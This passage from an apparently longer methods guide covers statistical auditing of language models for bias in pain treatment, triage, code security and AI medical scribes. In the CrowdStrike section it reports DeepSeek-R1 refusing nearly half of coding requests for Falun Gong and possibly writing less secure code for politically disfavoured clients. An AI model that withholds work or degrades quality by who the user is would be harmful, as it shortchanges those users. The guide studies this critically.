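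This means the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely within the margin. Suppose two audits both find a 2-point difference in opioid offers, with standard errors of 3 points and 8 points. Neither result is significant. The first audit's interval runs from −3 to 7 points and the second's from −11 to 15, so only the first audit can rule out a difference of 10 points.

By this method, all the differences in pain ratings in both studies were within one point of zero. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of the 238 were within a quarter of a point. The results for opioids were less precise. Young and Matthews could show that most of the 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid were within 10 percentage points of zero, but needed a margin of 16 points to cover all of them.

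The conclusion depends on the margin, so the auditor should set and justify it before seeing the data. Young and Matthews based their one-point margin on research suggesting that patients with chronic pain notice a change of about two points. They acknowledge that one point is generous for a difference between groups, because a small bias that affects every patient can matter even if no single patient would notice it.

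Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, planned an audit at the cancer registry of British Columbia to test whether language models could sort pathology reports as accurately as human experts. They used an equivalence test with a margin of 2 percentage points, assumed that the experts were right 98% of the time, and calculated that they needed 1,506 reports. Small samples, which they describe as an advantage of equivalence trials, are enough only if the margin is wide. For a paired test with 10% discordant pairs and no true difference, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 2 points requires about 2,140 pairs, slightly more than the 1,960 needed to detect a 2-point difference.

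A narrow interval is also of little use if the test could not have revealed a bias. For each of the six written cases, Llama 3.2 always gave the same pain rating, whoever the patient was. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which suggests that few of those decisions were close. A model that treats everyone alike in obvious cases may still treat people differently when the decision is less clear.

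### Why repeated runs do not replace cases

Running a few cases many times reduces the noise in each case's result, but it does not show what the model would do with a different case. Auditors may be tempted to do this because rerunning a model takes little effort, while writing a realistic case takes time and expertise.

The statistical penalty depends on the within-case correlation *ρ*, which measures how similar the results for the same case tend to be. With *m* cases and *k* runs of each, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information is

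$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose an auditor runs six cases 30 times each and the correlation between runs of the same case is 0.2. The 180 results are equivalent to 180/(1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 26, independent observations. The table compares this with other designs at the same correlation.

| Cases | Runs of each case | Total runs | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
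| 6 | 30 | 180 | 26 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 30 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 107 |
| 180 | 1 | 180 | 180 |

Running the six cases more times can never give more information than 30 independent observations would. Fifty cases with three runs each, the design Young and Matthews used for Q-Pain, give about four times as much information as six cases with 30 runs each, and require 150 runs instead of 180.

An analysis that ignores this can make a result look far more certain than it is. The safest approach is to average the runs of each case and treat each case as one observation, as Young and Matthews did in their second study. Their p-value was how often an average difference as large as the observed one would appear if the sign of each case's result were random. Six cases have only 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible patterns of signs, so even if all six results favour the same group, the p-value can't be lower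 than 2/64, or about 3%. That is too high to remain significant after a correction for seven identities, so their second study could not have confirmed a bias on those six cases.

The number of cases also matters when measuring noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues first measured a noise floor of 13.6% with four cases, then 8.7% with 16.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If an auditor makes 1,386 comparisons at the 5% level, about 69 should be significant by chance. Young and Matthews found 25. Tests on a handful of cases often can't reach the 5% level at all, so the low count doesn't show that the models are unusually fair. The comparisons also overlap because they all use the White man as the reference, so if the model gives him an unusual answer, all seven differences shift together.

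In the first study, Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other identity's pain slightly higher than White men's when only names conveyed race and sex. The largest difference, for Hispanic women, had a p-value of 0.015. Young and Matthews used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value in a group by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With seven comparisons, 0.015 became 0.10, which is not significant. The study used two White male names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name, the model would have appeared to favour all seven other groups.

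For the second study as a whole, they controlled the false discovery rate, as Kline and colleagues had done to decide which employers to name. The procedure ranks all the p-values from smallest to largest. At a 5% rate, the result in position *k* passes if its p-value is below 0.05 × *k*/1,386, and so does every result with a smaller p-value. To pass on its own, a result needs a p-value below about 0.00004. The smallest in this study was about 0.0007, which would have passed only if about 20 comparisons had p-values that low.

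A correction this strict can also hide real effects. When Young and Matthews corrected only for the seven identities within each configuration and measure, six differences remained, all in favour of Black patients. Four were differences of less than 0.2 points in pain ratings. In the other two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

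A hospital that uses this DeepSeek configuration shouldn't dismiss the two opioid results just because they failed a correction for 1,386 comparisons. It could retest both differences on new cases and correct for only two comparisons, since it would have chosen them in advance.

### Teams of models

Some clinical systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that discussion will correct individual errors. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether it also corrects bias. They took 120 cases from real, de-identified emergency records and changed only the patient's stated race, as in "a 47-year-old Black male". Five agents, each a copy of the same model, chose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The agents revised their answers over two rounds of discussion, and a final call to the model combined the answers into one decision.

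Wang and colleagues tested five models in four arrangements that determined which agents could read each other's answers, and ran each of the 20 configurations three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the average decision was more urgent for the Black version of the patients, and in the other three there was no difference. The average gap in each configuration was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level. Across all configurations, there were about 7,200 pairs of individual decisions. The decision was more urgent for the Black patient in 438 pairs and for the White patient in 121.

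In one case, a 47-year-old man who had once had a sudden cardiac arrest developed a fever after a medical procedure. When he was described as White, all five agents chose level 3 both before and after discussion. When he was described as Black, three agents began at level 2 and two at level 3, and after one round of discussion all five chose level 2. A doctor who saw only one version might find either level reasonable, especially because the agents' vote was unanimous.

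Wang and colleagues removed the patient's race from the text the model read when making the final decision. The gap changed by no more than about 0.02 of a triage level in any configuration, and not consistently in either direction. The agents had already read the patient's race and chosen the triage levels that the final step combined. Telling the model to ignore race at the final step failed for the same reason. Removing race before any agent reads the case eliminates the gap because the two versions become identical, but other details in a real record might still suggest the patient's race.

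They also propose giving each agent a version of the same patient with a different race. They report that this reduced the gap between the agents reading the Black and White versions by 67% to 94% when every agent could read all the others' answers. But that figure measures disagreement within the team. The final decision can't depend on the patient's actual race, because the team receives the same five versions whatever that race is. Removing race at the start also prevents the decision from depending on it, is simpler, and was about as accurate.

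### Testing the parts and testing the whole

The racial gap in a team's decisions may differ from the gap in its members' independent answers. In a chain of Qwen3 agents, the gap grew from 0.033 of a level in the independent answers to 0.064 in the final decision. In a Mistral chain, it shrank from 0.086 to 0.053. An auditor who tested only the individual model would have misjudged the size of the gap in both systems.

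Wang and colleagues have only weak evidence for their further claim that every model has an arrangement that amplifies its bias. The gap grew in 12 configurations, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one, which is close to what chance would produce if discussion had no consistent effect. If each gap were equally likely to grow or shrink, there would be about a 72% chance that all five models had at least one arrangement in which it grew. The case for testing the whole system doesn't depend on this claim, because the final decision is what affects the patient and nobody can reliably predict it from the parts.

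The answer format a system requires can matter as much as how its agents communicate. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) examined an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half of emergencies. The earlier study had required the model to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. It recommended emergency care four times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they did not establish how that product performs. But their results show why an auditor should use the deployed configuration, including its prompts and answer format. The pain studies required short, structured answers,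 so their results may not apply to a system that writes a full treatment plan.

### How much 57 runs out of 60 can prove

The 60 runs were not independent. They all used the same 120 cases, the three runs of each configuration were repeats, the four arrangements used the same models, and the five models probably learned from much of the same text. A result this one-sided would be practically impossible by chance in independent runs, but here a few cases in which the word "Black" happened to raise the urgency could have shifted nearly every run in the same direction.

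The gap is small enough for this to be possible. With Qwen3, when every agent could read all the others, 23 decisions were more urgent for the Black patient and six for the White patient, a net difference of 17 out of 360. Six cases that showed the same difference in all three runs would be enough to produce it. Wang and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not report confidence intervals that treat the case as the unit. Averaging the results for each case and then resampling the 120 cases would show how far the finding is likely to extend to other patients.

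Some of the figures are hard to explain by a few unusual cases. When Llama's agents were arranged in a chain, 22 decisions were more urgent for the Black patient and none for the White patient. Each case ran three times, so these decisions came from at least eight different cases. If each case were equally likely to favour either patient, all eight would favour the same one less than 1% of the time. This was the most lopsided of the 20 configurations, so it is weaker evidence than that probability suggests, but Llama never favoured the White patient in the other three arrangements either. Omar and colleagues also found slightly greater urgency for Black patients, using different cases and mostly different models. Their result is better evidence than another run of the same 120 cases would be, and it makes a small real effect more likely than not.

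### Whether the studies conflict

Young and Matthews found no difference that survived their strictest correction, while Wang and colleagues found a racial gap almost everywhere. The two results are compatible because Young and Matthews could easily have missed an effect as small as the triage gap, which amounts to about four more urgent decisions per 100 patients. For some configurations, they would have needed a difference of 9 to 11 percentage points in opioid decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

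Their results lean in the same direction. When the prompt stated the patient's race, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' on the Q-Pain cases, typically by 0.03 points out of 10. When the prompt used names instead of stating race, 12 of 17 did. The configurations shared cases, and some shared a model, so these counts have the same weakness as the 57 runs. Still, neither study found the pattern known from human doctors, in which Black patients receive less care. Young and Matthews suggest that training models to be careful about race may have caused the shift, but they did not test this.

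Wang and colleagues argue that the triage gap is harmful even though it favours a disadvantaged group, because moving one patient up the queue makes another wait. For 60 of the cases, they also compared the models' decisions with the triage level in the hospital's records. All five models underestimated urgency more often than they overestimated it, and four of the five were slightly more accurate for the Black version. If the recorded levels were right, the main problem may instead be that the models underestimate patients' urgency, and do so slightly more often when the patient is White.

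## DeepSeek-R1 and political terms: how to choose which attributes to test

Researchers tested models for bias in pain treatment and triage because earlier studies had found that doctors treat patients differently by race and sex. A model can also react to attributes that no study of doctors would suggest. CrowdStrike thought that DeepSeek-R1 might respond to terms that are politically sensitive in China, and tested whether these terms affected the security of the code it wrote.

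CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. To describe the client, it added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan" to the system prompt, the standing instruction a model reads before each request. Each model answered every task five times with each of 121 wordings, for a total of 30,250 responses per model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when checked against 85 responses that a CrowdStrike employee graded by hand.

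The share of seriously flawed code rose from 19% with no client named to 27.2% for an industrial control system based in Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, while Western models almost always wrote the code. Chance cannot explain a refusal rate that high. CrowdStrike ran the published model without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model. Before refusing, the model often wrote out a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning.

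CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from evidence that AI-written code is dangerous, and its report ends with an invitation to try one of those products. The data shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but the firm published flaw rates for very few of its 121 wordings. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected the firm of picking the worst results because it gave a figure for industrial control systems in Tibet but none for Tibet in general.

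### Whether chance could explain the Tibet figure

Each wording produced 250 responses (50 tasks, five runs each). CrowdStrike does not say how many responses its 19% baseline rests on. If that is also 250, and the test treats all responses as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.231\times 0.769\times\left(\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{250}\right)}\approx 0.038$$

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. The gap of 8.2 percentage points is about 2.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.03.

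CrowdStrike had 120 wordings to compare with the baseline. The result would be moderate evidence if this wording were the only one tested, but if none of the 120 had any effect, we would still expect three or four results this extreme by chance, about half of them in the direction of worse code. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, requires a p-value below about 0.0004. Even with a baseline large enough to make the 19% exact, the p-value would be about 0.001, which is still too high. The same 50 tasks appear under every wording, so an analysis that matched responses by task might give a smaller p-value, but CrowdStrike reports no such analysis.

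The comparison also changes two things, because the baseline mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives earlier figures from CrowdStrike's tests, including a 22.8% rate of flawed programs for industrial control systems when no group or place was named. If each condition had 250 responses, 57 programs would be flawed without Tibet and 68 with it. The gap attributable to Tibet shrinks to 4.4 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.26.

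The figure for the Islamic State is harder to attribute to chance. According to Tom's Hardware, the rate for an industrial control system rose to 42.1% when the request came from that group, and the model refused 61% of the group's requests. Even if refusals left only about 98 programs to grade, the p-value would be about 0.0003, which is just low enough to remain significant after the correction. But a model trained not to help terrorists might respond strangely to such a request, so this result is weak evidence of how it treats Tibetans.

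CrowdStrike could get much stronger evidence by pooling related wordings. Its list contains eight political or geographical terms, such as Tibet, Taiwan and "run by Uyghurs". The total fits a design that combines 12 client descriptions with nine options (the eight terms or none) and adds 13 named organisations:

$$12\times 9+13=121$$

Each term would then appear in 12 × 250 = 3,000 responses. If mentioning Tibet raised the rate by an average of 4.4 points across all 12 descriptions, comparing two sets of 3,000 responses would give a p-value of about 0.0001. The auditor would also need to correct for only eight comparisons. CrowdStrike says that mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. It may have pooled wordings to reach that conclusion, but it does not give the pooled rates.

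Pooling would give 3,000 responses, but they would be 60 attempts at each of the same 50 tasks, so they would provide little evidence about whether the effect extends to other programming work. An average over 12 kinds of client could also hide an effect that occurs with only one of them.

Random errors by the judge are unlikely to have created the gap. If it misjudged 9% of secure programs and 9% of vulnerable ones, observed rates of 19% and 27.2% would correspond to true rates of about 12% and 22%, so the errors would have made the gap look smaller. A more serious problem would be a judge that itself reacted to the word "Tibet" in the code or its comments. An auditor can prevent this by removing the client's identity from the code before grading.

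Refusals also complicate the comparison, because if a model refuses nearly half the requests for one group, the programs it writes may come from easier or harder tasks than the full set. The auditor should report refusals separately and compare flaw rates only on tasks that the model completed for both clients.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The most direct attempt to repeat the test is described in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong by gersonkroiz, who worked with a colleague in a research training programme. They ran 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's prominent terms and a control term, and saw no noticeable difference. They then replaced the five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, and later tried 282 samples from an existing security benchmark, graded by a program that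 scans code for known faults. They found no difference with either approach, and the model's general ability to solve programming problems also seemed unaffected.

These results are weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than they may seem. With 100 responses per term, a simple test would have had about a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, and about an 11% chance of detecting one from 22.8% to 27.2%. With 282 samples, the chances would have been about 64% and 23%. In the first attempt, the judge rated 85% of the control programs as vulnerable, which left little room for a political term to raise the rate. According to the post, CrowdStrike omitted many details of its design, and the post's team had no background in security.

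The difference between the 19% and 85% baselines shows how much a flaw rate depends on the tasks and the grading. A proper replication would need CrowdStrike's tasks and judging instructions, or a new set of perhaps several hundred tasks, each with its own grading guide.

Tests of other models give little sign that code security generally depends on who the user is. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B write more than 35,000 programs for users described by nationality, gender and experience. Security flaws followed no pattern across the 18 descriptions. But the descriptions did not include groups that a government opposes, so the study does not rule out an effect like the one CrowdStrike reported.

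There is better evidence that politics affects what DeepSeek's models will discuss. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with other models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China and 100 about topics sensitive in the United States. R1 differed from the other models only on the Chinese topics. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not differ from them on either set, so results can depend on the host as well as the model. *R1dacted* (2025) found similar censorship in DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, but at a much lower rate than in R1.

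DeepSeek's later models show the same pattern. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which measures whether models will help write political messages, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of ordinary requests but only 18% of those based on factual claims critical of China. For V4 Pro, the drop was 55 percentage points. These studies suggest that CrowdStrike's choice of terms was sensible, but none of them tested code, so they don't confirm that the terms lead to insecure programs.

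### Why the effect may be unintended

CrowdStrike suggests the flaws could be a side effect of Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". DeepSeek may have added training to comply, and R1 may have learned from it to associate names such as Falun Gong with something bad, which then affected its code. Deliberately raising the error rate by a few points would be a clumsy way to sabotage code, because the saboteur would still have to find the flaws to use them.

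Tom's Hardware relays another innocent explanation, that the model saw more good code from the United States than from Tibet. An auditor could test this by adding places that produce little software but are not politically sensitive in China, such as a small Pacific island state. If the model wrote equally bad code for clients there, a shortage of examples would be the more likely cause.

Some readers drew stronger conclusions than CrowdStrike did. Uren quotes US congressman Darin LaHood as saying the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security".

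### Four sources of attributes

CrowdStrike admits that the political biases it tested for were fairly easy to anticipate. For other systems, an auditor can draw the attributes to test from four sources.

| Source | Question to ask | Examples for a triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Protected categories | Which attributes does discrimination law list? | Sex, race, age, disability |
| Attributes the system can infer | What does the input give away? | Insurer, first language, neighbourhood, writing style |
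| Motives | Who could influence the system, and whom would they gain by harming or favouring? | Customers of a rival insurer, patients taking a sponsor's drug |
| Past complaints | Who has already reported worse treatment? | Patients of one clinic who say they were wrongly sent home |

Legally protected categories are the easiest attributes to list, but a language model can react to many others. To find ones a person might overlook, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model read 30 job, loan or university applications and propose attributes that might influence a decision. For each attribute, their software wrote two versions of many applications, one with more of the attribute and one with less, and compared the decisions using McNemar's test. This method found the expected effects of race and gender, and several effects that earlier studies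 of the same kind had missed. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 percentage points more often for applicants who seemed proficient in English and 4.4 points more often for those who wrote formally.

Reading the model's stated reasoning would not have revealed these effects. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another with identical finances but a different religious affiliation. It called the debt manageable in the first answer and an insurmountable concern in the second, and did not cite religion in either. Arcuschin and colleagues also hid biases in a model's instructions, and their software detected 85% of them. But the software can test only the attributes that the proposing model lists. That model is given only the applications, so it is unlikely to list Falun Gong unless an application contains related information.

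The auditor can fill that gap by considering motives. The auditor lists everyone who could shape the system, including its developer, the developer's government, sponsors and any company that trained it further, and asks whom each would gain by harming or favouring. The list would include the opioid manufacturer that paid Practice Fusion for its alert, although no discrimination law protects the manufacturer's competitors. CrowdStrike's wordings also included its own name and those of three other American security companies.

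Auditors can use a developer's motive to choose what to test, but the result may be the opposite of what the motive suggests. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, asked 24 American and Chinese models to help users gain power or take it from others. They expected the models to favour their developers' countries. Instead, models from both countries were slightly more willing to help the Chinese side take power from the American side than the reverse. An auditor who had tested only Chinese models, and only for hostility to the United States, could have mistaken a general pattern for a national one. Auditors can guard against this mistake by also testing each suspected attribute on systems whose makers have no such motive.

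Complaints can identify attributes that nobody would have predicted. They may come from the vendor's support records, patient groups or public databases of AI incidents. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in one such database, classifies CrowdStrike's finding as an incident with realised harm. The entry draws on news reports of the experiment, so an auditor should treat it as a lead, not as additional evidence. Complaints also over-represent failures that people can see, such as refusals. A Falun Gong member who receives unsafe code has no way of knowing that another client would have received safer code.

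### How long the list can be

Each added attribute makes the test larger, mostly because it needs its own pairs, and to a lesser extent because testing more attributes requires a stricter significance threshold. The table uses the earlier formula for a 2-point difference, with 10% discordant pairs, an 80% chance of detection and a Bonferroni correction.

| Attributes tested | Pairs for each | Total pairs |
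|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| 10 | 3,330 | 33,300 |
| 120 | 4,780 | 573,000 |

An auditor can save queries by screening attributes first. Testing 120 attributes with 300 pairs each, then retesting the ten with the largest differences on 3,330 new pairs each, takes about 69,000 pairs. Because the retest uses new cases, it needs a correction for only ten comparisons. Screening can miss real effects, however. An attribute with a true 4-point effect would reach the second stage about two times in three, and one with a 2-point effect about one time in four. The auditor should therefore send attributes with a strong motive or several complaints straight to the second stage. Including combinations of attributes makes the list grow much faster. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, found that adding a second attribute could change how models rank on fairness.

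### Negative controls

Changing an attribute in a prompt also changes the wording, and a model may react to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of them when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They also revisited a published study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style. When they compared each effect with that of a paraphrase altering about as many words, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

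The paraphrase is a negative control, a change that should have no effect. It tests the system's sensitivity to wording, while resubmitting an identical prompt reveals only random variation. Gender may still have an effect even if the flip rates are similar, so the direction of the changes matters here too. Yang and colleagues found a small but clear gender bias in a consistent direction when they applied their method to a model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

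The best control is often one that closely resembles the attribute being tested. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B solved 3.4% to 5.7% more problems with any of their 18 user descriptions than with none. An auditor who compared only one nationality with a blank prompt would have concluded that the model favoured that nationality. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of answers about international conflicts, found that stating the user's nationality changed the responses considerably, but that most changes favoured neither side.

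Martorell and colleagues used two kinds of control. They swapped nationalities between two neutral countries, a change that should not matter, and found no more bias than chance would produce. They also swapped American and Chinese nationalities in requests that models tend to refuse but that give nobody power. They found no bias there either, which suggests that the models were responding to the combination of nationality and power. A test of code security could similarly compare "based in Tibet" with "based in Portugal", on security tasks and on tasks with no security risk.

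A control has to be neutral for the system being tested. "Based in the USA" would be a poor control for DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly wrote its most secure code for American clients.

### Writing the plan down first

An auditor can choose among many wordings, models, judges and ways of counting refusals, and can try another combination with little effort. If an attribute has no effect and the auditor tries 15 independent wordings, there is a 54% chance that at least one will give a significant result at the 5% level. Vaccaro (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* by testing whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

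Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting data, the auditor records the hypotheses, exact prompts, model version, settings, judge, treatment of refusals and statistical test in a reliably dated document. Vaccaro recommends also recording how many prompts the auditor tried during development. The auditor can still explore other comparisons but has to report them as exploratory. If CrowdStrike had registered the wording about Tibet as its one main comparison, its p-value of 0.03 would not have needed a correction for 120 comparisons.

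The plan can cover models that do not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) developed its method on 14 existing models, registered it on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned the prompts to get a particular result from those six. An auditor who fears a developer might train a model to pass the test can lodge the plan with a third party and publish it only after the test.

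### Labels, names and dialect

The auditor also has to decide how to convey each attribute. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test whether this choice matters. In the prompts, users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer had broken the law. Three models answered the prompts, which conveyed the user's race or gender in different ways. For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues also asked the model to guess the user's race.

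| Cue | Example | How often GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A note that the user is a Black male | 99.3% |
| Name | A note that the user's name is Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversations | A previous chat by a Black man | Below 2% |

The three kinds of advice and three models gave nine comparisons between Black and White users. In eight of them, tests with at least one cue suggested that Black users got higher or more favourable answers, while tests with another suggested the opposite, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The same happened in eight of nine comparisons by gender. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time. The majority could be wrong, and with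 so many prompts even tiny gaps can be statistically clear. Still, a report that a model "favours Black users" could depend entirely on whether the auditor used names or dialect.

Changing the names mattered much less. Three lists with few names in common produced nearly identical shifts in the answers, with a correlation of about 0.99. The shifts produced by names and labels correlated at about 0.84, but those produced by dialect correlated with those from the other cues at only about 0.49. An auditor therefore learns more by adding a different type of cue than by adding 50 more names.

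One reason for the disagreement is that models often fail to recognise what an indirect cue is meant to convey. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by about $1,239 between the races it guessed, but by only $238 between the races the cues were meant to signal. Cues also change other features of the prompt. Dialect changes grammar and vocabulary, while earlier conversations add length and new topics. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than the other two models' answers, so it was probably reacting to the form of the language.

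Labels and dialect can have opposite effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examined 24,000 responses from two models on sensitive subjects. Stating that a user was Black made the models refuse more often, but writing in dialect reduced refusals to almost zero. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 19 models could appear unbiased, or even favourable to minorities, in a hiring audit that used only names, although the same models gave lower ratings to text in dialect.

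Explicit labels sometimes reveal more bias than indirect cues. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), naming someone as a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing a text in the dialect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) also found more bias when the prompt named the way of speaking and the ethnic background. Developers may have trained models to be careful with American racial labels but not with labels for German or Dutch speakers, though neither study establishes this.

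A label changes the least text, so it is the best cue for testing whether a model reacts to the attribute itself. The other cues should match what the system receives in use. A form with a box for sex supplies a label, while a chat service mostly receives names and writing styles. The auditor should report results for each cue separately. For dialect, a version in informal standard English is a useful control, since some models penalise informal writing whoever the author is. Tests of a service that takes speech from patients also need recordings, because a transcript does not preserve an accent.

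## AI scribes in the consulting room: testing a product through sound

A patient's voice can convey sex, age, region, first language and some disabilities, regardless of what the patient says. An AI scribe works from that voice, so an auditor has to test it with recordings. There is still little research on scribes. According to Medical Economics (2026), a University of Edinburgh review of how health services introduce them screened 1,333 search results and found only 13 empirical studies.

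### How speech becomes a note

Kuhn's *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) divides AI scribing into three stages. First, a microphone picks up the conversation and the device converts it into numbers by measuring the signal thousands of times a second. Speech recognition software then turns those numbers into a transcript. Several sequences of words may fit the same stretch of sound, and the software chooses between them using the sound and patterns learned from earlier data. It may also label who said what. Finally, a language model uses the transcript and a template to write a note. Each stage works from the output of the one before, so a symptom missing from the transcript will usually be missing from the note.

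A personal attribute can affect the output at any stage. A patient who speaks softly, or who points to the pain instead of describing it, gives the microphone less to record. Accents and speech impairments mainly affect the transcript. Kuhn cites research in which speech recognition transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients during home-health visits. At the last stage, a name or pronoun can change what the language model includes, as it did with Gemma and the London care records.

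Mistakes about who is speaking mostly affect patients who bring someone with them, such as a carer, a parent or an interpreter. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts with the wrong pronouns, and one draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, two of six products rated poorly at handling several speakers. General practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that summaries tended to get worse when more people took part or the patient switched between languages.

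Some newer systems have no separate transcript. Krčo and colleagues describe models that pass the sound directly to a language model, so the voice itself can influence the text the model produces.

### When one wrong word changes the note

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a paired test in which only the background noise changed. They mixed noise into copies of recordings of 272 simulated consultations, then put the clean and noisy versions through the same speech recogniser and language model. Mild office, cafeteria and traffic noise raised the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken) only slightly, from 16.5% to 17.3%. But the share of outputs that another model judged unsafe rose from 13.6% to 27.2%.

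Those shares correspond to 37 and 74 consultations. Even if no consultation was unsafe in both versions, a fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 74 to 37 less than once in a thousand attempts. Chance is an unlikely explanation, although the result depends on what one judge model classified as unsafe.

The word error rate does not reflect this damage because it counts every word equally. In one example, a patient could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless, but the transcript changed this to three or four steps. In another, the transcript omitted the word "don't" and so recorded a rash that the patient had denied. An auditor comparing two accents should therefore check clinical facts in the notes as well as words in the transcripts.

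*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated all six products "excellent" on background noise, but that rating reflected whether they kept irrelevant sounds out of the note. A product can do that and still mishear the patient. Noise also matters when the auditor is studying something else. If one group of speakers records in a quiet studio and another in a busy clinic, the auditor cannot tell whether a difference in the results comes from the voices or the rooms.

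### Tests that changed the speaker

Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested one scribe in a simulated primary-care clinic. They corrected the transcripts of consultations with actors, turned them into scripts and generated new recordings with synthetic voices, so the accent changed while the words stayed the same. They gave the accent to the patient in some versions and to the doctor in others. HealthManagement.org's *Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test* adds that the accent test used 70 consultations based on five scenarios, and that people with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents recorded some of the patients' lines.

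The number of errors did not differ significantly by accent, with p-values of 0.85 for patients and 0.98 for doctors. But 70 consultations across five scenarios are only enough to test 14 combinations of voices five times each. Even if one accent had produced more errors in all five scenarios, a test based on the direction of the differences would give a p-value of 2/32, or about 6%. Pooling the accents helps only if they all have a similar effect. The study is therefore evidence against a dramatic failure, but it could miss a scribe omitting noticeably more for one accent.

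The question remains open for other reasons too. *Accents Still Confuse AI* describes systematic transcription errors across accents, and clinicians in the interview study blamed accents or unclear audio for some of the wrong medical terms they had to correct. Draper and colleagues themselves found that the scribe sometimes missed final sounds that carry a negation, and replaced rare words and names with other words. Most of the resulting errors in the summaries were omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent note.

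Human and synthetic accents led to similar numbers of errors. This supports using synthetic voices, at least for a pilot, although the comparison used few recordings.

Draper and colleagues also had actors perform four scenarios in five personality styles. Summaries had a median of 3.5 errors for extraverted patients and 1.5 for conscientious ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 20 consultations lasted between 7 and 19 minutes, so some contained more information that the scribe could omit.

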